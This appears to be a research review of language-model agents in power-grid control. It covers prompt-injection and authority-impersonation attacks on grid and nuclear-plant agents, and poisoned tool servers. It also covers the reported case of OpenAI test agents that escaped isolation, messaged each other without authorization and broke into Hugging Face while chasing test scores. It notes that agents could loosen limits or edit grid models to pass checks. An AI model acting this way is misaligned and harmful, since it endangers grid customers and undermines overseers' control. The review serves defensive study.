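In Rafy's experiment, a schema check released 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials under attack, the same number as with no check. The design guaranteed this result because Rafy made every hostile command fit the schema. The commands also came from a random generator set to choose an unsafe action 84 percent of the time, so the figure does not estimate how often a real agent would issue unsafe commands under attack. The experiment does show that checking a command's format does not reveal its effect on the grid.

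Schemas can still limit what an agent requests. Developers can narrow the allowed range of a setpoint, or leave out the tool for opening branches so that no text can produce a valid call to it. The remaining commands still need a calculation of their consequences, which the second condition in Rafy's rule provides with a power flow.

### What the first experiments tested

The first experimental study of these threats, *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2024), predates most grid agents. Li, Yang and Sun knew of only one earlier work on the subject, the list by Ruan and colleagues. They defined two attackers. The first adds text to messages that a utility's language model receives from the public, and never sees the model's output. The second, usually an insider, can question an assistant and tries to extract data that the assistant should keep private.

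For the first attack, Li and colleagues asked five models whether each of 423 public news messages reported an incident at a renewable-energy plant. The models were correct 88.9 to 93.8 percent of the time. Li and colleagues then added a sentence to each message that told the model to answer yes, answer no, or reverse its answer. Accuracy fell to between 33.5 and 59.3 percent.

Some of the failures were more complete than these averages indicate. When the added text told the models to answer "no", all five scored 52.2 percent and identified none of the incidents. They had evidently answered "no" every time, which was correct only for the roughly half of messages that reported no incident. Telling the models to reverse their answers worked less well. Following that instruction every time would have cut accuracy to roughly 6 to 11 percent, but the models still scored between 33.5 and 43.4 percent.

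In the second attack, the models received electricity-meter statistics with instructions to give only summaries. Every model refused a plain request for the raw data in all 100 tests, but disclosed the data in all 100 when the request took a different form. The data came from a public US government source, so nothing confidential leaked.

The study shows that instructions in ordinary-looking input could control the five models it tested. It doesn't show that text could reach grid equipment, because the models had no grid tools and sent no commands. The models, which include GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, are also several generations old.

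Later studies let the models take actions. Lee and colleagues judged attacks by whether the simulated plant lost a critical safety function, rather than by what the agents wrote. In Xia's tests with three Claude models from 2026, a false note saying verification was unnecessary led two of them to approve some unsafe requests, although the models often checked the data without being told to.

### What the attacker controls

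The published studies make very different assumptions about the attacker, which the table compares. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a safeguard for agents that try to bring an overloaded grid back within its limits, gives the attacker the most control over text. The attacker can rewrite the model's standing instructions and add text to everything the model observes throughout the task.

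| Study | Text | Measurements | Grid records | Tools and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Public messages, or questions to an assistant | No | No | None in the test |
| Rafy | Documents and other context | Trusted | Trusted, with errors tested separately | Attacker knows the schema but can't call equipment |
| Zhou and colleagues | Standing instructions and all observations | Attacker can alter what the model reads, not what the checker reads | Trusted | Trusted |
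| Lee and colleagues | Messages through four channels | No | No | No operator credentials, but one channel is a compromised agent |
| Mylonas and colleagues | Operator requests | Data returned by tools | Not among the attacks | Services may become unavailable |
| Xia | A false note, in some tests | Data from solar units, but not from SCADA or smart meters | Accidental errors only | Checker trusted |
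| Blakely | None | Trusted | Trusted | Attacker holds a valid credential |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Messages from a tool server | Not a grid study | Not a grid study | Attacker controls a server |

An attacker who controls a tool server can influence an agent without planting anything in a work order. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to the Model Context Protocol, the model chooses tools by interpreting their free-form descriptions, so whoever writes the descriptions can influence the choice. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* recounts a case, reported in 2025, in which an update to a tool server made the server secretly copy every email it handled to an attacker. In tests of general-purpose agents, Maloyan and Namiot cut the success rate of attacks from 52.8 to 12.4 percent by making servers prove their permissions and authenticate their messages.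 These checks would not stop a malicious work order that arrives through a legitimate server.

Rafy's safeguard doesn't depend on what the model has read, but it does need the state estimate and the network model to be correct. Xia's attacker falsifies some of the measurements used to produce that estimate. For a utility comparing defences, a good result against Rafy's attacker is therefore only weak evidence of protection against Xia's.

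None of these studies includes an attacker who can deliberately alter the grid records. But several existing agents can edit a grid model, so an attacker who controls only text may be able to alter the records through the agent. If the safeguard uses the same file, an injected instruction could change a line's rating, which could let a later unsafe command pass the check. A utility can prevent this by keeping the safeguard's copy of the grid model where the agent can't write to it.

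## How do agents behave when misled, and when nobody misleads them?

Hostile text causes harm only if an agent acts on it. The most detailed test of how agents respond to such text is NRT-Bench, Lee and colleagues' simulated nuclear plant, where an attacker keeps sending messages to a team of language-model operators. Researchers have also tested agents on ordinary grid studies with no attacker present, and AI companies have reported cases in which agents went beyond their tasks on their own.

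### A control room run by language models

NRT-Bench has five operator roles. The senior reactor operator has final command, and a reactor operator and a turbine operator run the two sides of the plant. A field operator takes minor actions, and a safety advisor reviews the others' decisions. In each run, the same model plays all five roles.

The plant is a simplified simulation with 14 variables, such as coolant pressure and reactor power. At every step, ordinary software updates them and determines whether each of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core, is intact, degraded or lost. An attack succeeds only if a function is lost, which immediately ends the run.

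Many earlier tests asked another language model to judge whether a reply was harmful. In NRT-Bench, whether an agent fails depends on what it does to the plant, such as shutting off cooling, and not on how alarming or polite its reply is.

The attacker can send up to ten messages in a session. After each one, the attacker receives a short summary of its effects, including whether the software blocked it and whether it disturbed a safety function. High-impact actions need approval from a human supervisor, simulated by a set of fixed rules.

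Lee and colleagues had a language model write the attacks, recorded the sessions, and replayed 149 of them against four other models. All four are among the smaller models their makers offer, though Lee and colleagues call them "frontier" models.

| Model | Sessions that ended with a safety function lost | Share of 149 | Sessions in which only this model failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
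| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |

The gap between 13 and 18 sessions is too small to rank the models. Fifty sessions, a third of the total, caused at least one model to fail, but none caused all four to fail. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' vulnerabilities barely overlap.

The results support only the weaker conclusion that an attack's success against one model is a poor guide to its success against another. There is no sign that one model is especially strong where another is weak. If each model had failed at its own rate, independently of the others, at least one would have failed in about 55 sessions, and there would almost certainly have been no session in which all four failed. That is close to the actual result. Each model also faced each session only once, so some failures may have been bad luck that a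 second run would not repeat.

Lee and colleagues calculate that requiring unanimous approval from all four models for each action would have stopped every successful attack. They call this an upper bound because a real attacker could adapt to the panel and look for its weakest model. The calculation also leaves out the harm from blocking legitimate actions. On a grid, if one model blocks load shedding during an emergency, the overload continues.

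### What a fixed replay can show

Replaying the same messages to every model removes one source of error, since no model faces a luckier or more inventive attacker than the others. But the replayed messages don't change in response to what the model does. The attacker wrote the later ones for a different team of agents, so they may make little sense to a team that reacted differently to the opening messages.

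New attacks succeeded far more often than replayed ones. Lee and colleagues also had the attacking model write new sessions against two of the four models, with 574 valid sessions for each. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7 percent of them and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5 percent. Haiku had the lowest failure rate in the replay but was clearly the weaker of the two against an attacker that could adapt, so a utility that chose between them on the replay results might have chosen the wrong one.

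The choice of sessions probably explains part of this gap. Lee and colleagues replayed only sessions with at least three attacker messages, but they report that almost all successful attacks worked within the first three. Because a run ends when a safety function is lost, this rule would have removed every attack that succeeded with its first or second message. Some of the recorded messages were also aimed at one particular model, which may bias the collection toward that model's weaknesses.

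The fresh sessions better show what a determined attacker could achieve, although their success rates partly reflect the skill and luck of the model that wrote the sessions. Neither set of figures estimates how often a working control room would face such an attack.

### The same defences with different models

NRT-Bench includes ten optional guardrails, software rules that allow, change or block a message or action. One checks the sender's signature, another requires two operators to agree on serious actions, and a third requires agents to cite a written procedure. Lee and colleagues ran half of the fresh sessions with all ten switched on. GPT-5.4 mini's failure rate was 27.1 percent without the guardrails and 20.2 percent with them. Haiku's was 36.4 percent without them and 38.5 percent with them.

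GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku differed most when the plant started in normal operation with every guardrail and the safety advisor active. Adding the advisor reduced successful attacks against GPT-5.4 mini from 15 to 1 out of 72, while successful attacks against Haiku rose from 24 to 31 out of 72.

This may be because the advisor is itself a language model. In the logs, the Haiku version approved many requests from people who falsely claimed authority, while the GPT version vetoed the same requests. Lee and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the guardrails. Several of them act only on structured output, such as a formal request for action, and Haiku seems to have written more of its harmful turns as ordinary prose.

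The evidence that these defences failed to protect Haiku is stronger than the evidence that they harmed it, because a rise from 24 to 31 failures in 72 sessions could easily be chance. The guardrails did not help GPT-5.4 mini in every condition either. When the plant started with a coolant leak and there was no advisor, the model's failure rate was 23.6 percent without the guardrails and 29.2 percent with them, a difference that could also be chance.

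A grid operator can't assume from these results that a defence will keep working after a vendor replaces the model behind an assistant. The operator needs to repeat the tests, even if the rules around the assistant stay the same.

### From a nuclear plant to a grid

As in NRT-Bench's reactor control room, staff in a grid control room have separate roles, need approval for serious actions, and receive messages from vendors, regulators and field crews. In the fresh sessions, impersonating an authority was the most effective kind of attack, with a success rate of 37.8 percent against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2 percent against Haiku. This weakness isn't specific to reactors, so an agent that obeys someone posing as a plant manager may well obey someone posing as a grid supervisor.

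NRT-Bench's measure of harm is harder to transfer to a grid. In the simulated plant, a safety function is either lost or not. A grid can lose N-1 security while every flow stays within its limits, and a test that counted only actual overloads would record no harm. A grid version would need to run a contingency analysis after each action.

The physics also differs, since each alarm in the simulated plant depends on a single variable, while the effect of opening a power line depends on flows throughout the network. Lee and colleagues say their results concern how a team of agents behaves under attack, not reactor physics. The percentages shouldn't be read as failure rates for grid agents.

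### Errors in ordinary grid studies

NRT-Bench counts an unsafe action as a successful attack only if there was hostile input. Two benchmarks from June 2026 measure how agents perform on grid work when nobody interferes. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on steady-state studies, which use the power-flow calculation. The agents had to find the most dangerous pairs of simultaneous outages on the IEEE 39-bus network.

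The network has 46 branches that can fail, which gives 1,035 possible pairs. An agent may test 80 of them with a DC power flow and must then submit a list of 20. It also has two tools that rank the pairs by rough estimates, and one for redispatch. Separate software, which the agent can't consult, calculates the severity of all 1,035 pairs and scores the list. The main score is

evidence-backed recall = |R ∩ V ∩ W| / |W|

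where W is the set of the 20 truly worst pairs, R is the set the agent reported, and V is the set it tested. A pair earns credit only if it belongs to all three. An agent that guesses a dangerous pair without testing it gets nothing, and neither does one that tests the pair and leaves it out of the report.

The table shows how many of the 20 worst pairs each method reported with evidence, averaged over eight versions of the network with different loads and generation.

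| Method | Pairs tested, of 80 allowed | Worst pairs reported, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple script that picks heavily loaded branches | 80 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Random choice | 80 | 1.6 |
| Command-R 35B | 19 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 28 | 0.3 |

The best language model did worse than a simple script. The models had the script's ranking as one of their tools, so a model that tested the top 80 pairs in it would probably have matched the script. GPT-5.5's score varied widely between versions of the network. Qwen3.5 relied on the other ranking tool, which performed no better than chance on this measure.

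The weaker models often failed at routine parts of the job. Mistral-Nemo stopped long before using up its allowance and requested some tests twice. Command-R tested 2.6 of the 20 worst pairs on average but formally submitted a report in only one of its eight runs. None of the models tried redispatch to reduce the danger, although a script that used it cut average severity by 7.7 percent.

Omissions matter in such a study because an engineer may take a pair's absence from the list to mean it is safe. Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for an unsupported conclusion that a dangerous case is secure. But their test is a pilot and leaves out voltage limits. Three of the four models were small enough to run locally, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models now available.

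*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on dynamic studies, which simulate the seconds after a disturbance. In one task, the agent received a computer model of a solar plant whose controls reacted far too strongly. The model failed all eight quality tests. The agent had five attempts to repair it and could change only four control settings, called gains.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten of their runs, usually by cutting the gains to about a tenth in a single step. Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine and typically needed two steps. In its failed run, it kept adjusting some of the gains without removing the remaining oscillation. Software enforced the rule about which settings the agent could change, so the test doesn't show that the models would have followed the rule by themselves.

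In the other task, the agent had to choose the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them in the commercial program PowerFactory, and test possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the task in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller model, never completed it. Zhang and colleagues found that most of Haiku's and Qwen's failures came from trouble operating PowerFactory, not from misjudging which short circuits were severe.

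The numbers in the completed runs were mostly close to the true values. For one fault, though, every model that finished put the lowest voltage at 68 to 72 percent of nominal instead of the reference simulation's 65.5 percent, which made the grid look healthier than it was.

GPT-5.5 did much better in the short-circuit study than in the search for dangerous outage pairs. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the agent had more guidance in the short-circuit study. Its prompt laid out seven steps and offered ten faults, while in the outage study the agent had to plan its own search among 1,035 pairs. Engineers may get more reliable work from an agent if they supply the procedure instead of asking the agent to devise one.

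*PowerBench* (2026), which uses synthetic data about power equipment, found the same pattern as the feeder test by Tripathi and colleagues. Many failures occurred after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, and models struggled most when a question involved several devices. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which covers 41 families of tasks, therefore checks the solution itself. Its software recalculates the engineering quantities behind each answer and lists any limits the solution would violate.

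### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also take actions that nobody requested or allowed. The evidence from grid research is mixed. The model on the Greek network twin took such actions when it ran without its approval barrier, while Xia's Claude agents often took extra care with solar-export requests. The most serious known cases come from AI companies' own tests.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have been isolated reached the internet through a shared service for installing software, left messages there for one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed them to do this, and they were mainly looking for answers to their test. OpenAI attributes the behavior to four patterns: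 cheating for a better score, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorization, and adopting other agents' goals. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. One agent noted in its recorded reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorized, then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution.

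The behavior had started earlier, with a first unauthorized message that OpenAI dates to May 12. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. In separate incidents, Anthropic's models broke into outside companies from test environments. Leo Simonovich, a security executive at Siemens Energy, argues in the trade magazine POWER that operators of critical infrastructure should treat all of these cases as near-misses.

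An agent restricted to grid simulation may be able to escape its isolation through a service that supplies it with software or files, if that service also connects to the company's network. The utility has to secure the service as part of the isolation.

Grid work naturally includes some impossible tasks, such as when no redispatch can bring every line within its limits. If an agent's instructions or training reward only a passing solution, it may loosen a limit or edit the grid model to get one. Developers can reduce this risk by accepting "no solution found" as a valid result and by keeping the limits where the agent can't change them.

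The incidents do not show that a grid assistant is likely to attack a control system. OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit software, which is a very different task from running power flows. It had also reduced their safeguards for the test and was mainly using a research model that it did not intend to release. The agents entered outside computing and data platforms, not industrial controls. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the behavior. The company made that judgment itself, after the event, and a utility that runs a model on its own computers would not have those guardrails unless it built similar ones.

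### Stormbreaker

A utility's agent combines a model with particular instructions, tools and network connections, and changing any of these may alter its behavior. The U.S. Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER, worked with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to develop Stormbreaker, a testbed for studying such combinations in power systems and other industrial control environments. The department announced it on July 16, 2026, in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*.

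Stormbreaker extends an earlier testbed, Mjölnir. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), Mjölnir users upload an AI model and run attacks against it to measure how likely it is to behave unsafely or disclose private data. Stormbreaker adds tests of language models and agents in changing environments, and covers how both attackers and defenders might use them.

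One of its two main methods is "configuration transfer", in which the user changes one or more parts of the system, such as the prompt or the set of tools, and measures the effect in a controlled experiment. This suits the problem seen in NRT-Bench, where a safety advisor protected one model but not another. A utility could keep its guardrails and instructions fixed, replace only the model, and test whether the protection still works.

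In "limit discovery", the user makes a scenario harder until the agent fails. In the outage search, the user could reduce the number of pairs the agent may test, or move from 39 buses to several hundred, until the agent's list is no better than a random one. The operator would then know roughly how large a study to trust the agent with.

The U.S. Department of Energy announcement contains no test results. It invites utilities, grid operators and technology companies to ask for demonstrations or to collaborate.

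## How could a wrong command become a cascading failure?

A wrong command usually changes one thing, such as the position of a breaker or the output of a generator. The command leads to a cascading failure if the grid's response disconnects more equipment, and each disconnection puts more strain on the equipment still connected. Three events, none involving a language model, illustrate the mechanisms: the North American blackout of August 14, 2003, the attack on Ukrainian power companies in December 2015, and the Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025.

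### One open line in the three-bus network

In the triangular network of 120 MW lines, a 150 MW load at bus 3 puts 100 MW on line 1–3. If an agent's command opens that line, all 150 MW immediately moves to the path through bus 2.

| | Load of 110 MW | Load of 150 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Flow on line 1–3 before the command | 73 MW | 100 MW |
| Flow through bus 2 before the command | 37 MW | 50 MW |
| Flow through bus 2 after the command | 110 MW | 150 MW |
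| Share of rating after the command | 92% | 125% |
| Result | Within limits, but no spare path | Overload |

An overloaded line may stay in service for some time. The current heats the conductor, which expands and sags until it touches something or a relay disconnects the line. Once either line on the path trips, bus 3 loses power. The generator at bus 1 loses its only load and speeds up, and its protection system shuts it down. If an operator cuts 30 MW of load before a line trips, the flow falls to 120 MW and the other four fifths of the demand still has power.

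With a load of 110 MW, the same command removes N-1 security without overloading any line, so an operator who checked only the flows would see nothing wrong. Before the command, any one of the three lines could fail and the other two could carry the load. Afterwards, lines 1–2 and 2–3 form a single path, so a fault on either one blacks out bus 3.

At a load of 150 MW, the network lacked N-1 security even before the command, because losing any line would have overloaded the rest of the network. It can survive the loss of a line only at loads up to 120 MW. If the operator had followed the N-1 criterion and kept the load within that limit, the wrong command would not have overloaded anything. Flows redistribute in the same way whether a storm or an agent opens the line, so the margin that operators keep for ordinary faults also covers a first wrong switching command, but not a second.

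### Overloads and protective relays

*August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's report on the 2003 blackout, describes a similar sequence on a much larger network. Four high-voltage lines belonging to FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, were carrying less than their rated power when they touched trees that the company had failed to cut back. As each line tripped, its power moved to the remaining lines, and the voltage fell and then settled until the next trip. Eventually lines began to trip from overload.

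Some overloaded lines stayed in service for a long time, including one that carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. Others tripped quickly because of relays that estimate the distance to a fault from the ratio of voltage to current. Both a short circuit and heavy load at low voltage produce a low ratio, so the relays disconnected lines that had no fault.

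The investigators concluded that these relays made the blackout spread much further and faster, although they did not cause it. Without them, the grid might have deteriorated slowly for 15 minutes to an hour, which could have given operators time to cut some load. A relay protects one piece of equipment using measurements taken nearby, and disconnecting a line to protect it can push another line over its limit. Relays therefore limit the physical damage from a wrong command more reliably than they limit the size of the outage.

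### A control room without alarms

FirstEnergy's operators did not cut load, partly because they didn't know they needed to. Their alarm software stopped working at about 14:14, and nothing in the system was designed to alert them when that happened. The server that ran it failed at 14:41. The software, still frozen, moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the operators, and the alarms still didn't work.

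The rest of the control system still collected correct measurements for most of this time, and operators could still send commands. They could have searched the displays by hand if they had known the alarms were down. Instead, they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy, and discounted phone calls from neighboring companies that had seen lines trip. When technicians and operators discussed a full restart, after 15:42, the operators thought the grid was already too precarious to lose the system's remaining functions during a reboot.

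The regional coordinator, MISO, also had incomplete information. Its state estimator lacked live data from one high-voltage line in Ohio, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force lists this gap among the causes of the blackout. FirstEnergy did not routinely use an effective contingency analysis. Later simulations showed that after one of FirstEnergy's major lines tripped at 15:05, a further failure would have pushed the grid past its limits. The full cascade started about 65 minutes after that trip, more than twice the time operators were allowed for restoring their safety margin.

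An agent that summarized alarms for these operators would probably have made the same mistake, because it would have received no alarms. To help in such a case, it would need to check that the alarm system was running and compare that system's output with the raw measurements. Otherwise, a summary showing no problems could give operators another reason to dismiss a phone call warning of trouble.

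### Lost balance and islands

Thousands of events occurred in the last few minutes of the 2003 blackout, between 16:10:36 and 16:13, and overloads don't explain this stage. Line trips had already cut most of the paths that brought power to Detroit and Cleveland from the west and south. At 16:10:38.6, the last major line between northern Ohio and Pennsylvania tripped. Power then took the only large route left, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario and into Michigan from the east. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW in less than a second.

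Generators on a large alternating-current grid normally turn in step. The surge pulled some regions out of step with others, and power swung back and forth between them. Within two seconds, the flow between Ontario and Michigan had reversed. The swings caused relays to trip more generators and lines, including some lines that had carried normal loads a moment earlier.

These trips split the grid into islands, areas with no remaining alternating-current connection to the rest. Each island has to balance its own generation and load. The one around Cleveland had too little generation, so its frequency fell, even after automatic equipment disconnected about 1,750 MW of customer load. Power plants then shut down to avoid damage from the low frequency, including a 1,223 MW nuclear unit, and the island became even shorter of power. The Detroit area briefly had more generation than load when it separated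 from Toledo and Cleveland.

Québec connects to the rest of the eastern grid almost entirely through direct-current links, which pass on disturbances less readily, so it lost only a small area that Ontario supplied directly. In the Maritimes region of Canada, automatic protection was counterproductive. A scheme designed for the loss of the link to New England disconnected 380 MW of generation, although the link was still in service.

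A steady-state power flow leaves out these swings, so a wrong command that looks safe in one could still cause similar swings. To reproduce them, the investigators used a model that advanced in quarter-cycle steps, 240 per second, and included relays, load shedding and generator controls.

### Voltage collapse and voltage rise

Voltage that is too low or too high can spread a failure. On a heavily loaded grid, lines at low voltage must carry more current to deliver the same power. The extra current uses up more reactive power, which lowers the voltage further and can end in voltage collapse. Investigators ruled out voltage collapse as the cause of the cascade in the 2003 blackout. They found that low voltage accompanied the power swings but did not cause them.

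In Spain and Portugal in 2025, the voltage rose instead. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, gives the order of events in its briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* adds the last step.

| Time on April 28, 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz loses 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Five provinces lose another 928 MW |
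| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula's generators fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:23 | The direct-current link to France trips |

Many of the generators had been absorbing reactive power, which helped hold the voltage down. When one disconnected, the voltage rose to the level at which other generators' own protection disconnected them. The margin was small because Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, close to the level at which some plants shut off. Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts. Small units such as household solar panels also disconnected, which left some transmission lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage further.

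According to ENTSO-E, automatic load shedding operated in both countries but couldn't stop the collapse, because the voltage was too high. Load shedding counters falling frequency. When voltage is too high, disconnecting customers may worsen the problem by further reducing the load on the lines. An agent or operator that treated load shedding as safe in any emergency would have been wrong here.

The Iberian blackout cut off electricity to more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The Spanish government's inquiry ruled out a cyberattack, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. The Iberian grid separated from France and Morocco 24 seconds after the loss in Granada. The agents that Tripathi and colleagues tested took about that long to answer one question, so an agent of that kind could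 not have helped after the first trip.

### Breakers opened by intruders

On December 23, 2015, intruders gained remote access to three regional power distribution companies in Ukraine and used the companies' own software to open circuit breakers at their substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. A US government team that studied the attack with Ukrainian officials attributed the breaker operations to several people working from outside the companies.

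The intruders in Ukraine could cause outages without a cascade because, on many distribution networks, each customer depends on a single path, so an open breaker cuts off everyone beyond it. The outages stayed local, and staff restored power within hours, largely by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The attack shows that valid commands from the wrong source can black out customers and that manual control can shorten an outage. A utility that came to rely on agents and let its field crews shrink would lose some of that protection.

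### What could an agent set off?

Researchers and engineers discuss four ways agents might start or worsen a cascade. The evidence for them varies, and two are supported only by argument. A harmful command could come from injected text or from an agent's own error, and the grid would respond the same way to both.

| Scenario | Evidence for agents | Nearest real event | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
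| One harmful switching action | Simulated, without a cascade | Ukraine 2015 | N-1 margin, narrow authority |
| A series of individually acceptable steps | Only argued | Voltage control before the Iberian blackout | New contingency analysis after each step |
| Many DER moved together | Only argued | Fast output changes in Spain | Limits on speed and group size, reserves |
| Several operators' AI systems reacting to one another | Simulated, without language models or a cascade | None of the three blackouts | Small steps, regional coordination |

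#### One harmful switching action

In Rafy's experiment on a 14-bus network, a random generator proposed 461 unsafe commands across 1,000 trials. According to Rafy, 330 of them would each have overloaded a branch, 66 would have split the network into islands, and 65 would have cut off too much load. Grouped by action, 231 of the commands would have opened a branch and 165 would have changed a generator's output. These figures imply that changing generator output would have caused as many overloads as opening branches, so removing an agent's access to breakers would not make it safe.

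The shares are weak evidence about real grids, because the unsafe commands came from the eight most severe options in each case and Rafy assigned the branch ratings himself to make the limits matter. On a grid that operators keep N-1 secure, opening one line should not overload another. Redispatch could still cause an overload, because N-1 security covers the loss of equipment, not arbitrary changes in generator output.

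Each of Rafy's trials also stops after one action. An overloaded branch stays connected in the model, so the experiment can't show whether losing it would cause other branches to trip. To find out, researchers would need a simulation with relays, load shedding and generator protection, like the one investigators built for the 2003 blackout. They would also have to keep the agent running as lines tripped, since its next command might limit the failure or spread it.

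The most direct way to limit this scenario is to restrict which equipment the agent can operate. On an N-1 secure grid, an agent that can switch only one breaker can at worst cause a disturbance similar to a fault that operators already plan for. An agent that can switch breakers across a region could cause disturbances beyond those plans.

#### A series of individually acceptable steps

Two commands that are each safe alone can cause an overload together. Suppose the three-bus network has a load of 110 MW, and an agent proposes to open line 1–3 and to move 15 MW of load from a neighboring network to bus 3. If the agent only opens the line, the path through bus 2 carries 110 MW. If it only moves the load, line 1–3 carries about 83 MW and the other two lines carry about 42 MW each. If it does both, the path through bus 2 carries 125 MW, 5 MW over its rating. Software that checked each command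 separately against the same starting state would approve both.

Recalculating the flows after the first command would catch this overload. It would miss the loss of N-1 security that the command caused, because every flow was within its limit. Only a new contingency analysis shows that the next fault would black out bus 3.

Human operators took a comparable series of reasonable steps before the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. Power was oscillating between distant parts of the grid. While the voltage was low during the oscillations, operators disconnected shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage. The French and Spanish operators also followed an agreed procedure that damped the oscillations but lightened the load on transmission lines and raised the voltage, which was still within its permitted range. Staff had to reconnect the reactors manually, and at 12:32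 only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, so these steps alone don't explain it.

An agent could take such steps faster than a human team, leaving less time to notice that the margin was shrinking. A utility could limit the agent to one change per contingency analysis. The delay of a few minutes would matter little in routine work such as preparing for maintenance, but it could do harm in an emergency, when an operator would have to take over.

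#### Many DER moved together

A single home battery has almost no effect on a transmission grid, but an agent that manages thousands of batteries and solar units could change their output all at once. A large, sudden change in total output can disturb the frequency of the whole grid or the voltage in one area.

The Iberian inquiry offers the nearest real evidence, although no agent was involved. Many renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output. When such a plant changed its output quickly, its reactive power changed just as quickly, regardless of the local voltage. ENTSO-E found that some plants had no limit on how fast they could change, and that a fast change could have an effect comparable to switching equipment on or off. A setpoint command sent to many of these plants at once could therefore disturb the voltage even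 if each setpoint was ordinary and each plant carried out the command correctly.

Operators hold reserves, which are generators and other resources that can quickly replace lost output. Reserves help if an agent turns off too much generation, but they may not help with a voltage problem in one area. Preventing large, sudden changes is better protection. Developers can give each agent a small group of devices, limit how fast the group's total output may change, and let the devices adjust their reactive power to the local voltage. Automatically disconnecting individual units is less dependable because it protects the unit but can add to the disturbance, as it did in Spain.

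#### Several AI systems reacting to one another

The most detailed study of this scenario is *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organization RAND. It models the grid as a game with two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers, decide how much to consume. Each player's payoff is based on its own costs or benefits, with a large penalty subtracted when total generation and consumption don't match. The system's score combines all players' costs and benefits and subtracts the same penalty once.

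At each step, the simulation picks one player at random and lets it choose a new level. It also cuts some players off from communication at random, and a player that is cut off repeats its last choice. Otherwise, the probability that the player chooses action a is

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

where u(a) is the payoff from the action, given what the others are doing, and the sum runs over all actions a′ that the player can consider. A larger T makes the player more likely to choose the best action. Poor choices always remain possible.

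In the main test, Tapia and colleagues let players "with AI" consider every level, while the others could consider only levels near their current one. They gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each kind, and also tested giving it to six players of only one kind. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

With few AI players, the system's score rose steadily toward its maximum, near zero. With more of them, it improved faster, but more of the runs later fell toward a much worse state, with a score of about minus 4.5 million, and those that settled there did not recover. Tapia and colleagues attribute this to the size of occasional bad choices. Players restricted to nearby levels could make only small mistakes, which the next player could correct, while players with the full range could make large ones that the others, moving one at a time, often couldn't make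 up for.

"AI" in this simulation therefore means a wider choice of actions. The study used no language model, and its AI players did not choose more intelligently in the test that produced the decline. Separate tests gave AI players faster decisions, more reliable communication or a higher chance of picking the best action, and none of these changes caused the decline. The tests mostly changed one capability at a time, so the study doesn't show whether a player with both more options and better judgment would do the same damage.

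Restricting every player to nearby levels prevented the collapse. The score settled at about minus 970,000, far better than the bad state but well below the roughly minus 15,000 that the system reached with a few AI players. This supports limiting how much an agent may change at once, though it also suggests that very tight limits would lose some of the benefit.

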